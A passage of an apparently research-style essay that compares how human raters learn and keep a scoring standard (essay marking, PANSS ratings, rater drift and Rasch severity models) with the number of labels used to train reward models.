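| Textures hid those areas, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects, and decoy blocks hid them | 7.7 |
| All of these visual clues were missing | 20 |

The players' routes help explain the delays. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did so. With all the visual clues gone, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original. Many gave up before the end, so the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The people who struggled most may have been the most likely to quit, so the 20-minute average may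 be too low.

The experiment comes close to the test proposed earlier for the two explanations of the gap between people and machines. With unfamiliar pictures, similar players needed 11 times as long to finish a game with the same rules. If people were fast mainly because they learn efficiently, the change should have slowed them only a little. Misleading pictures also slowed people more than blank ones did, so a wrong prior can be worse than none. Raters might similarly struggle with a standard that contradicts common sense.

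To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, on versions of a smaller game. The program took about as long to learn without the familiar objects, meanings and clues about where to walk as it did with them. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to an assumption about visual similarity built into its neural network.

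The program's results also provide some evidence that people learn efficiently. It needed about four million actions to finish the small game, while people needed about 3,000. People took 20 minutes to finish a harder game without their visual clues. At the rate they pressed keys in the small game, that would be roughly 65,000 actions, about one sixtieth of what the program needed for the small game. They still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals, so this remaining advantage may also have come from prior knowledge. The program was also a 2017 design that began with no experience, so the comparison is weak evidence about a model that has already trained on large amounts of text.

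The experiment has a more basic limit for value learning, because the game has one correct ending that players only have to discover. Most of the knowledge that helped them was factual, such as what a ladder is for. Nobody had to decide whether reaching the door was worthwhile or whether one ending was fairer than another. The results show that hidden knowledge can make learning look easy, but not how much of people's knowledge about values is of this kind.

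### The uncounted corrections of childhood

If adults bring a prior to rater training, other people may have taught them much of it in childhood. In his 2000 book *Empathy and Moral Development*, the psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated that parents try to change the behaviour of children aged two to ten every six to nine minutes on average, or about 50 times a day and more than 15,000 times a year. He drew on studies in which researchers observed families at home, including a 1971 study of mothers and two-year-olds by Minton, Kagan and Levine.

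At 15,000 a year, corrections add up to 120,000 over eight years, the same order of magnitude as the 200,000 choices Asghari and colleagues used to train their conventional system. By this count, the person who learns to score from 20 essays has already received a very large number of labels, though most were about conduct and hardly any about essays.

The total is very rough. It extrapolates from short visits with a limited number of families to a whole childhood, and parents may behave differently when someone is watching. Many corrections also repeat earlier ones or have little to do with values. For example, a child who hears "put your shoes on" for the hundredth time learns almost nothing new about right and wrong.

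The figure is too low in other respects. It leaves out the reasons parents often give along with corrections, and a single reason can cover many cases. It also leaves out what children learn from praise, stories, siblings and teachers, and from watching how people treat each other.

### Learning a new rule from a few examples

A child may receive many corrections without needing them all. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues found that adults can learn some new rules from very few examples. They gave people examples of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked what else the rule forbade. A rule might forbid only causing an outcome, such as leaving litter on the floor, or also allowing it, such as walking past litter that someone else dropped.

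Their explanation uses the size principle. If examples are drawn at random from all the ways of breaking a rule, each one is more likely under a narrow rule than under a broad one that also covers it. For n examples and a rule that covers |h| cases, the probability is

(1/|h|)ⁿ.

Suppose the broad rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one. Three examples in which someone causes the outcome then multiply the odds of the narrow rule over the broad one by eight, and ten multiply them by about a thousand. The learner can infer that walking past litter is allowed without being told, because the absence of that case from the examples is evidence for the narrow rule.

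In the experiments, people concluded from a single example of someone deliberately causing the outcome that the rule covered only causing it. One example would only double the odds in the calculation above, so the participants probably already expected rules to work this way.

Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested where that expectation comes from in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017). Participants who first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome than participants who first learned three rules against causing one.

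This is efficient learning, and old labels don't explain all of people's speed. But the participants were adults who already knew what a rule was and understood the difference between causing and allowing. They only had to choose between two readings of a rule, which takes one bit of information. Learning theory predicts that a few examples will be enough when a learner has so few candidates left.

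### Inherited, cultural and schooled knowledge

What adults share may come from biology, culture or school, and only culture and school involve supervision by other people. Research on infants suggests which parts come first. Dubey and colleagues cite findings that babies as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes, and that they begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. They can tell a safe step from a cliff at about 18 months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. The earliest abilities are the most likely to be inherited, although a two-month-old has already spent many hours looking at the world.

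Dubey and colleagues suggest that the earlier children acquire a kind of knowledge, the more it matters in the game. Their results support two levels of importance better than a full ranking. Hiding the objects slowed players to 7.7 minutes, and removing visual similarity slowed them to 7.6. Removing meanings slowed them to 4.3 minutes, and hiding where they could walk or climb slowed them to 4.7.

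Culture supplies more specific knowledge, such as the idea that a key opens a door. It can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess and hid rewards elsewhere on the screen. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. If the players had voted on where to go, they would have agreed almost perfectly and still missed most of the reward. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much as they did.

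Schooling probably explains some of the agreement about essays. English teachers agreed with each other more than business executives did. Practice may have made the teachers more consistent, or people who already judged writing in the usual way may have been more likely to become English teachers. Diederich and colleagues drew all their readers from universities and the educated public, so their study has no unschooled group for comparison. Although these readers had many years of education, the scores of any two typically correlated at only about 0.31.

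## Experiments that train raters and measure the change

Raters in testing programmes agree much more after a short training than the untrained readers of 1961 did. The training may teach people the standard, or it may mainly identify those who already judge much as the experts do. Researchers can try to separate these possibilities by testing raters before and after training, or by comparing trained raters with untrained ones.

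### Twenty essays in 32 minutes

Attali recruited 48 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. All were native English speakers living in the United States. About two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, but none had much grading experience. They scored 20 essays from a college-level test, in which the writers gave their views on a topic of general interest. Sixteen experienced raters had already scored the same essays, and the average of their scores determined the correct score for each essay.

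Trainees completed training and certification in a single session, which took 32 minutes on average. They spent less than five minutes on the scoring guide and sample essays before they started scoring, and those who studied them longer at the start did no better. After each essay they saw the correct score, but no explanation of it. An exact match earned three points, and a score one point off earned one. To pass, a trainee needed 38 of the 60 possible points, for example from ten exact scores and eight one point off.

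Eighteen of the 48 passed. Fourteen of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback, all within 30 hours of the training. Attali compared their scores with those of the 16 experienced raters.

| | 14 new raters | 16 experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the reference score | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Variance due to differences between essays | 62% | 64% |
| Variance due to differences in severity between raters | 5% | 10% |
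| Remaining variance, including inconsistency and personal taste | 34% | 27% |

(The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.)

The new raters differed less in severity than the experienced raters but were less accurate about individual essays. Their scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the reference scores, compared with 0.88 for the experienced raters. If grades follow a bell curve, this means that the new raters would agree with the reference about which of two essays is better 78 per cent of the time, and the experienced raters 84 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the experienced raters because each of them contributed one sixteenth of the reference score, but the variance shares suggest that this accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.11 gap in correlation.

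The same shares imply that the scores of two new raters would correlate at about 0.65 and those of two experienced raters at about 0.70. Both figures are more than double the 1961 median of 0.31. Twenty correct scores contain too little information to teach someone to rank essays, so the new raters must have got most of that ability elsewhere.

Attali also estimated the common factor behind each group's scores. The two factors correlated at 0.98, so the new raters, as a group, measured almost exactly the same quality as the experienced ones. The correlation leaves out each rater's individual errors, so it does not show that one new rater could replace one experienced rater.

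A careless rater can get fairly good results by giving long essays high scores. The new raters do not seem to have done this, since their scores correlated less with essay length than the experienced raters' scores did. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how well their scores matched the same writers' results on a second essay and on a test of reading and verbal reasoning.

### Teaching or selection

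The 14 new raters came from a larger group of recruits, most of whom failed. The median recruit earned 35 points. If the 20 training essays had the usual mix of scores, someone who gave every essay a 4 without reading it would also have earned about 35. The experienced raters earned between 40 and 56 points on the same essays, with a median of 48.

The session was good at identifying accurate raters. Among the 14 who finished, points earned in training correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on the later essays, even though the weakest trainees were no longer included. The seven with the most points had a median correlation of 0.82 with the reference score, compared with 0.74 for the other seven. Some of this difference may have existed before training. Of the 26 recruits who reported some or extensive grading experience, 13 passed, compared with 5 of the 22 with little or none. However, Attali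 found no statistically significant relation between experience and points. People who learn quickly from feedback would also have done well both during training and afterwards.

Attali thinks the feedback did teach people where the boundaries between scores lie. The evidence is that the 14 new raters between them never gave an essay more than three different scores, always adjacent ones, whereas the untrained readers of 1961 gave every paper at least five. This comparison is weak, because the 1961 study had more readers and a longer scale, and nobody had removed the readers who disagreed with the experts. Attali's figures are also hard to reconcile with the variance shares, which imply an average variance of about 0.43 among the scores for one essay. If 23 essays received the same score from everyone and 57 received two scores, as Attali reports, the average variance can be at most about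 0.35.

The experiment had no second group scoring the same 20 essays without feedback, so it does not show how much the feedback contributed. Attali accepts that the successful trainees may simply have applied what they already knew.

### Scoring before and after training

Testing the same people before and after training gives a more direct measure of what they learn. ETS did this when it wanted to know whether it could hire readers without its usual qualifications. In *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)* (Powers, Kubota and colleagues, 1998), experienced and inexperienced readers scored one set of essays before the standard training and another set after it. The experienced readers had graduate degrees, taught university courses and had scored essays for ETS. The inexperienced readers had at least a bachelor's degree but had never done this kind of scoring.

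Training made readers more accurate, especially inexperienced ones, many of whom then scored as accurately as experienced readers. *Qualifying Readers for the Online Scoring Network* (1998), a smaller study by the same team, found similar results for essays that analyse an argument.

These results show that training taught the readers something, but also that a test could have found good readers without training. Meadows (2006), in *Can We Predict Who Will Be a Reliable Marker?*, a review for the English exam board AQA, reports that several inexperienced readers in the first study were as accurate as the experienced ones before training began. The study had no untrained group, so practice or an easier second set of essays could explain part of the improvement.

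The measure of accuracy was lenient too. Powers and colleagues suggested a pass mark of about 90 per cent, counting any score within one point of the correct one as accurate. If the essays had the same mix of scores as those in Attali's study, a reader who gave every essay a 4 would be accurate 89 per cent of the time by this measure. A certification test with this pass mark therefore needs plenty of very good and very bad essays.

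Some studies have included untrained raters for comparison. Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer (1992), whose study Meadows reviews, divided professional English teachers and lay people into trained and untrained groups. Agreement was fairly high within all four groups and higher in the trained ones, but professional background made no significant difference. Attali points out that agreement within each group does not show how well its members agree with raters outside it.

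Sugita (2012) compared five trained and five untrained raters on 40 scripts and found that the untrained raters were more severe. In Breland and Jones (1988), *Remote Scoring of Essays*, one set of readers trained together and worked under supervision, while another set worked at home with only written instructions. Scoring at home was less effective, but the lack of supervision may have mattered as much as the lack of training.

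### Severity and consistency

Raters can become more accurate by using the scale better, making fewer careless errors or ranking the essays better. Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, tried to measure some of these changes separately. Before and after training, eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters scored the content, rhetorical control and language of essays from an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles.

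FACETS is a program that estimates how severe each rater is, taking into account which essays that rater scored. In its simplest form, the underlying model is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − S − Fₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives the score k, B is the quality of the writing, S is the rater's severity, and Fₖ is the difficulty of getting a k rather than the score below. If one rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, a rater one unit more severe who is deciding between those two scores would choose the 4 27 per cent of the time.

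The program also measures each rater's consistency by how far their scores depart from the model's predictions. Careless raters will depart from the predictions, and so will careful raters who rank the essays in an unusual order. When raters become more consistent on this measure, part of the improvement may therefore be that they agree more about the order of the essays.

Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, these differences shrank and most raters became more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making each rater's scores predictable than at getting different raters to give identical scores. The study was small and had no untrained comparison group, but Bijani (2019) found a similar pattern when 20 raters scored speaking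 tests from 200 people before and after training. Agreement improved, but some differences between raters remained.

More training or experience does not reliably remove differences in severity between raters. *Tools for the trade*, a Cambridge Assessment paper on marking, cites a 1997 study by Lunz and O'Neill in which retraining did not affect examiners' severity. Davis (2014) cites research in which essay raters became more consistent with themselves as they gained experience, but not necessarily with each other. However, Lim (2011), in a study that Attali reviews, followed 11 raters for months and found that novices who were unusually severe or inconsistent at first later fell within the normal range.

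Severity accounted for only 5 per cent of the variance in the scores of Attali's new raters. This need not contradict the findings above, because those raters had seen the correct score after every training essay, and people who were far too strict or too generous would have struggled to pass. Among the experienced raters, who had each scored thousands of essays, severity still accounted for 10 per cent of the variance.

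Meadows explains that British exam boards often correct for severity afterwards by adjusting all of an examiner's marks up or down. This can introduce errors, because an examiner who is too severe on average may still have given a particular essay the right score.

### Group discussion or working alone

If raters learn a standard mainly by discussing difficult cases, those who train in a group should become more accurate than those who train alone. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) tested this with 66 raters on a writing test in Georgia, who were randomly assigned to six teams of 11. In three teams, raters trained as a group, and a trainer led discussions of example essays. In the other three, raters studied the same essays at their own pace and each met individually with a trainer twice.

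Both groups learned to score ideas, organisation, style and conventions (grammar and mechanics) on separate five-point scales. For each scale, they studied 18 essays with scores and short explanations, then scored ten practice essays and read an explanation after each one, for a total of 112 scored examples across the four scales. The 62 raters who finished then scored the same 50 essays, and Raczynski compared their scores with those of four experts.

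Raters matched the expert score about 71 per cent of the time for ideas, 76 per cent for organisation, and 73 per cent for style and for conventions. More than 99 per cent of all scores were within one point of the expert score. Training alone and training in groups produced almost the same overall accuracy, although most people who trained alone finished in six hours and the groups took nine.

Raczynski calculated beforehand that a study of this size had about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a small difference and a 66 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Even so, the margin of error for ideas rules out a difference of more than about four percentage points in either direction. The true margin may be somewhat wider, because raters in the same team shared a trainer and were not fully independent.

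Accuracy depended much more on the essay than on the training method. Raters who trained alone matched the experts' score for ideas about 79 per cent of the time when all four experts had independently agreed, but matched the majority's score only 63 per cent of the time when one expert had differed by a point. Discussion did not help with these harder essays. For organisation, accuracy fell from about 83 to 66 per cent among raters who had trained in groups, significantly more than the fall from 80 to 69 per cent among those who had trained alone. Raczynski left out essays on which the experts split evenly, so accuracy in ordinary scoring would probably be lower.

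Two earlier studies that Raczynski reviews also give little support to group discussion, though neither assigned raters at random. In one, both individual and group training made raters more consistent. Individual training did more to reduce differences in severity, while group training did more to stop raters from giving an essay the same score on every scale. In the other, raters who trained alone online were more accurate than those who trained together.

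For raters like these, example essays with scores and short explanations seem to provide most of what training can teach. But all of Raczynski's raters had worked on at least one earlier scoring project, so the two methods may have produced similar results partly because the raters had little left to learn. The study also had no untrained group. Both groups had matched the experts 64.7 per cent of the time on the earlier project, but the later essays were different, so the higher figures for those essays do not measure the effect of training.

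### Frame-of-reference training

Both of Raczynski's groups received frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed to help managers judge employees. Raters learn what each aspect of performance covers, see examples of good and bad performance, and practise applying the scale. An older method, rater error training, warned raters against suspicious patterns, such as giving too many high scores or the same score for every aspect.

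Rater error training made ratings look better without making them more accurate. In an experiment by Bernardin and Pence (1980), which Raczynski describes, 72 undergraduates received one of the two kinds of training or none, then rated two instructors on 13 aspects of teaching. Students trained to avoid suspicious patterns gave fewer high ratings and fewer uniform ones, but their ratings were less accurate than those of students with the other training or none. They had learned what a set of ratings should look like, but a good instructor may deserve high ratings for everything.

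Pulakos (1984) provided some of the clearest evidence that a short training can teach a standard. She randomly assigned 108 undergraduates to frame-of-reference training, rater error training, both, or neither. Each session lasted 75 minutes. The students then watched five recordings of managers talking to employees and rated the managers on five aspects of their performance. According to Raczynski, students who had received only frame-of-reference training were the most accurate, and those who had received only rater error training were the least accurate. Because the study used random assignment and included an untrained group, selection is unlikely to explain these differences.

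The trained students must also have been better at telling which performances, or which aspects of them, deserved higher ratings. Pulakos measured accuracy by correlating the students' ratings with those of experts, and a change in severity alone could not have raised that correlation. One possible reason for the improvement is that the aspects had technical definitions. A student who does not know which behaviour counts towards which aspect will give some high ratings to the wrong aspects, and a trainer can correct this in a few minutes.

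Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined the results of 29 studies of rater training, most of them about job performance. According to Raczynski, they found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. This supports training raters over selecting them, but accuracy in such studies usually means agreement with experts who use the same definitions the trainees have just learned. The result therefore shows that people can quickly adopt a trainer's standard, but not that the standard is good.

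### A psychiatric rating scale

Psychiatric rating scales use definitions that are less familiar to most people than the idea of a good essay. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) measures symptoms of schizophrenia, and a short version, PANSS-6, has six items, each scored from 1 to 7. In *Standardized training in the rating of the six-item positive and negative syndrome scale*, Kølbæk, Dines and colleagues (2021) trained 104 staff at a Danish psychiatric hospital to use PANSS-6.

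The staff first rated a video of an interview with a patient. They then watched an introduction to the scale and rated five more interviews, seeing the correct scores after each one. Agreement between raters improved on every item except blunted affect (reduced expression of emotion). By the end, 72 per cent of the staff were rating within the accepted limits, including 91 per cent of doctors and psychologists but only 60 per cent of nurses, although everyone had received the same training.

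The limits were generous, since a rater could be up to two points off on each item and six points off in total. On a seven-point item, a rating of 4 is within two points of every score except 1 and 7. Agreement may also have improved partly because raters saw a different interview each time and some patients may have been easier to judge.

*The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* reviews a pilot study in which Kobak and colleagues tried more personal training. Twelve people with no experience of the full scale took a course on CD-ROM, then interviewed patients while an expert watched by video link and gave individual feedback. Their agreement with independent experts rose from 0.19 before training to 0.52 afterwards. Their interviewing skills improved after the sessions with an expert but not after the course alone. Trainees on this scale have to draw out the right information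 as well as score it, so examples with correct scores may teach only part of the job.

People with more relevant knowledge may start much closer to the standard. For a German trial of antidepressants, 17 psychologists and 4 psychiatry residents learned to use two depression scales by rating videos. According to *Peripheral blood and neuropsychological markers for the onset of action*, their accuracy and agreement were already high in the first rating and rose during training.

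### Scale, consistency and order

In essay scoring, short training seems to affect how people use the scale and how consistent they are more than how they rank the work. If so, people from different backgrounds should still rank the work somewhat differently after the same training. *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?* (Royal-Dawson and Baird, 2006) compared four groups of markers with different backgrounds on a national English test for 14-year-olds in the United Kingdom. All 57 markers had English degrees, attended two days of training, received feedback on their early marking, and marked the work of the same 98 pupils.

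| Average correlation with the chief marker | Whole test | Shakespeare reading task | Shakespeare writing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| English graduates | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Trainee teachers | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Teachers new to marking | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Experienced markers | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The differences between the groups were small and appeared mainly on the two Shakespeare tasks. Royal-Dawson and Baird found no significant differences on the general reading and writing parts of the test. Teachers who had never marked the test did about as well as experienced markers, so the graduates' lower correlations probably had more to do with a lack of teaching experience than of marking experience. Two days of training did not fully make up for the graduates' lack of experience.

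Markers agreed well on the order of pupils but often disagreed on their results. The test placed each pupil in one of six levels, and markers gave the same level as the chief marker only 61 per cent of the time, although they were within one level 98 per cent of the time. A small error or a small difference in severity can move a pupil across a boundary.

These markers had all studied English, so the study could not show how much a degree in the subject matters. In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington (2010) had a wider range of people mark answers from the English exam that pupils in England take at about 16. Their 359 markers were examiners, trainee English teachers, English undergraduates and undergraduates in other subjects. The four groups were equally accurate overall, though some groups found certain questions harder to mark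 reliably. Examiners were more consistent than undergraduates but no more consistent than trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners.

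## Records of scoring programmes: whether a shared standard lasts

Training experiments usually test raters within hours or days, but raters in a testing programme have to apply the same standard for weeks, and often again the next year. The few dozen examples used in training are nearly all the supervision raters need if they keep the standard once they have learned it, but if they gradually lose it, the programme has to keep supplying more.

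### Upkeep in working programmes

NAEP gives its raters further training in small amounts. Under NCES's *Calibration* (2008), all the raters on a team score a common set of about 10 to 20 papers after any long break, including lunch, and whenever the trainer wants. The trainer reviews the results and, if necessary, goes over the standard again. At one set a day, a rater would score 50 to 100 of these papers in a five-day week, more than the 30 to 48 scored in practice and certification.

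Programmes also check raters during real scoring. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, describes the checks used for an English test that about 1.7 million students took in 11 American states and territories in 2017. As ETS recommends, the scoring system mixed in check answers with known scores. These made up 5 per cent of the total, and raters did not know which they were. A second rater independently scored 15 per cent of answers, and supervisors used both results to decide whose work to review. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, programmes may retrain raters who do badly on check answers, rescore their work or dismiss them.

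Telling a real decline from bad luck takes many check answers. Suppose a rater normally matches the experts 85 per cent of the time. Even if nothing has changed, she will match them on 75 per cent or less of a set of 20 check answers about one time in six. With 100 check answers, this will happen less than one time in a hundred. If 5 per cent of answers are checks, she has to score about 2,000 answers to reach 100 checks.

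Experts do a much smaller share of this work, because many raters can score the same check answers. In Palermo's data, 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to check answers, about 485 each. Those scores covered only 15,087 different check answers to 432 questions, or about 35 per question, which is similar to the number of scored answers NAEP uses to train a rater on one question. The total number of check answers is also not far below the 20,000 labels that were more than enough for the efficient method of Asghari and colleagues. But the reward model learned from every label, whereas the check answers mainly measured how well raters applied a standard they had already learned.

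### Measuring each rater's severity

Statisticians call the model behind the FACETS program the many-facet Rasch model. A longer version than the one Cushing Weigle's study needed also allows for the difficulty of the task:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − S − Fₖ.

The new term, D, is the difficulty of the task. As before, B is the quality of the work, S is the rater's severity and Fₖ is the step up to score k. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds.

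Suppose a neutral rater, with a severity of 0, is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. For a rater who is 0.5 logits more severe, the right-hand side is 0.5 lower. Her odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are e^(−0.5), or 0.61 to 1, which is a probability of 38 per cent. For a rater who is 0.5 logits more lenient, the probability is 62 per cent.

Real differences in severity can be larger. *Assessing the Reliability of the Framework for Equitable and Effective Teaching* applied the model to eight supervisors who rated apprentice teachers. Their severities ranged from −1.57 to 0.80 logits, or from −0.50 to 0.80 without the most lenient supervisor. The table shows how such differences affect the rating of a performance on the boundary between two scores.

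| Rater's severity in logits | Chance of the higher of the two scores |
|---|---|
| −1.57 (most lenient supervisor) | 83% |
| −0.5 | 62% |
| 0 (neutral) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.80 (most severe supervisor) | 31% |

Those estimates give each supervisor a single level of severity. Detecting drift requires models that allow severity to change over time, and Uto (2022) explains several in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*. The simplest adds one number for each hour, day or session to represent the average severity of all raters in that period. If one rater becomes half a logit stricter and another half a logit more lenient, the average stays the same and the model misses both changes.

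Other versions estimate a separate severity for each rater in each period but treat the periods as unrelated. This wastes information, because a rater's severity on Tuesday is usually close to her severity on Monday. Uto's model assumes that each new severity comes from a bell curve centred on the previous one. It also estimates the width of each rater's curve, which is wider for raters whose severity drifts more.

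A change that all raters share is harder to detect. If all raters become half a logit stricter in June, and nobody has scored June's essays at any other time, the model fits the scores equally well if the raters haven't changed and June's writers are half a logit less able. Programmes can tell these explanations apart by having raters score old or pre-scored essays. ETS is still working on methods for this, as in Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*.

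### How long calibration lasts

ETS has studied how often raters need to recalibrate for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Wendler and colleagues had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each to see whether calibrating less often made them less accurate. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that daily calibration may not be necessary. But new raters might need it more often, and the essays in the study did not have the mix of scores that raters normally see. The researchers also saw signs that accuracy may depend on the type of essay question.

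Time away from scoring seems to do more harm. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that GRE raters were less accurate in real scoring after longer gaps between sessions. This fits the three-day result if raters forget a standard only when they stop using it. However, raters who take long breaks may also differ in other ways, such as having less time for the work.

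Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, found that new raters became more accurate on average as they gained experience, though some improved more than others. An extra training session with a mentor raised their accuracy by about six per cent on calibration essays and by less on monitoring essays, the check essays given during real scoring.

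Choi and Wolfe explain the difference by gatekeeping, meaning that calibration had already kept out raters who were scoring badly. Suppose a rater is 80 per cent accurate on good days and 60 per cent on bad ones. If retraining raises her share of good days from half to four in five, her average accuracy on calibration essays rises from 70 to 76 per cent. But if the calibration test keeps her from working on any of her bad days, her accuracy on monitoring essays is 80 per cent both before and after retraining. The retraining has still helped, because she can work on more days. In the same way, a programme's records can look steady while its raters' grasp of the standard rises and falls.

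A short calibration test cannot identify every day on which a rater will score poorly. Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, asked 45 raters to score 75 GRE essays as a calibration test and then another 100 to simulate real scoring. Raters who were more accurate on the first set tended to be more accurate on the second. Longer tests predicted later accuracy better, but a ten-essay test gave 87 per cent of raters the same pass or fail result as the full 75. The significance of that figure depends on the pass rate, because if 90 per cent of raters passed the long test, passing everyone without a test would match its results 90 per cent of the time.

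Ricker-Pedley also tried failing any rater who gave a score far from the correct one. Results under this rule correlated more strongly with later exact agreement, but short tests that used it classified raters much less accurately. Large mistakes are usually too rare for ten essays to reveal them reliably. A rater who makes a large mistake on one essay in 50, on average, has an 82 per cent chance of scoring ten essays without making one, but only a 22 per cent chance of scoring 75.

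### A state programme with 1,329 raters

Palermo's records cover far more raters than the GRE studies, and the scores come from real scoring work. The raters scored short pieces of writing and answers to research tasks on a scale from 0 to 2. All had a four-year degree and had passed an interview. After training much like NAEP's, they had to match the experts' scores on at least seven answers in a set of ten. They had two chances, and a score two points off meant failing the set.

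Such a test lets many weaker raters through. A rater who would match the experts on only 60 per cent of answers in the long run has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least seven out of ten. With two attempts, the chance of passing rises to about 62 per cent, or slightly less because of the rule about large mistakes.

Scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average, equivalent to a one-point mistake on about one answer in seven. A rater who gave every answer a 1 would be off by 0.67 points on average if each of the three scores were correct equally often. The raters as a group became neither more nor less accurate over time, but individual raters varied considerably from one answer to the next and from day to day.

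Palermo then divided the variation in accuracy by source. Differences between raters accounted for about 3 per cent of it, differences between questions for another 3 per cent, and differences between teams for less than 1 per cent. Differences between answers accounted for 22 per cent, because some were harder to score than others. The remaining 71 per cent had no identified source.

The 3 per cent figure understates how much raters differed. Whether a rater makes a mistake on a given answer depends heavily on chance, so even large differences between raters explain little of the total variation. The variance between raters was 0.004, a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. A rater one standard deviation better than average would therefore make a one-point mistake on about one answer in ten, and a rater one standard deviation worse on more than one in five. The average student's result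 depends on only a few answers, so the choice of rater can affect it.

Results on the qualifying test weakly predicted accuracy in real scoring. Raters who passed despite giving a score two points off were later off by an average of 0.02 points more per answer than others with the same rate of exact agreement. This equals one extra one-point mistake in every 50 answers. The test may be more useful than this comparison shows, because people who failed it never scored real answers and so couldn't be included.

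Experience, level of education and current work as a teacher made no difference to accuracy. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found similar results for an English essay. According to Palermo's summary, new raters, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate overall and changed in similar ways over time.

Background knowledge may still be important. All the raters in Palermo's data had at least a university degree and had passed the qualifying test. The comparison shows that a second degree or a teaching job adds little to this. The explanation based on shared background concerns how many examples someone without a similar education would need, which the comparison does not show.

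The type of answer mattered more than any of these personal characteristics. Scores for writing tasks were off by 0.044 points more than scores for research tasks, over twice the difference linked to large mistakes in the qualifying test. Each research task had its own rubric specifying what a full answer should contain. Raters scored the writing tasks with general rubrics, each covering one purpose, such as persuading or telling a story, for a range of ages. Palermo thinks the general rubrics probably gave raters too little guidance, but also that the quality of writing may be more subjective. If the rubrics were the problem, more detailed instructions might improve accuracy without extra examples.

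### Whether raters drift together or apart

Individual raters can drift a lot even when the average score stays steady. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American secondary school pupils take for university credit. They found that some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on. Others changed how often they gave each score, as would happen if a rater began to favour the middle of the scale.

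A rater's severity can change within days. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reviews a study by Congdon and McQueen (2000) in which 16 raters scored the work of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. The same raters were significantly stricter on some days than on others. McKinley and Boulet (2004) followed raters on a test of clinical skills for three months and found that some drifted, even though the group had been stable over shorter periods.

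A programme can adjust scores using estimates of each rater's severity, but the estimates go out of date. Harik and colleagues (2009), whose work Park also reviews, found that adjustments improved scores on a clinical skills test when the estimates were no more than one or two months old. After five or six months, the adjustments no longer helped and could make the scores worse. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) reports that, in a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014, individual raters' severity and consistency changed so much that they were difficult to predict from one year's exam to the next.

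In at least one case, raters moved towards the average severity after receiving feedback. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods while they scored an exam essay in California. The researchers gave feedback to team leaders, who passed it on to the raters. But Park reports that a controlled comparison did not show that the feedback worked. In an earlier study by Wilson and Case (2000), raters continued to drift despite feedback every half-day, and the feedback helped some of them more than others.

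Raters who drift together agree more, but they may not become more accurate. If experts would give a batch of essays an average of 3.0 and the raters all settle on 3.2, they will agree more, but all of them will be slightly too generous. Some of the apparent movement towards the average may also be due to chance. A rater who looks unusually strict by chance in the first period will probably look more typical in the second without having changed.

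Over several years, the group's standard seems to move much less than its members' individual standards. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scoring of mathematics stayed fairly stable, while scoring of short English answers became slightly stricter. For essays, raters became slightly stricter on some aspects of writing and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' results was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. Measurement Incorporated, which also employs Palermo, is a scoring company, so it has an interest in showing that human scoring is reliable.

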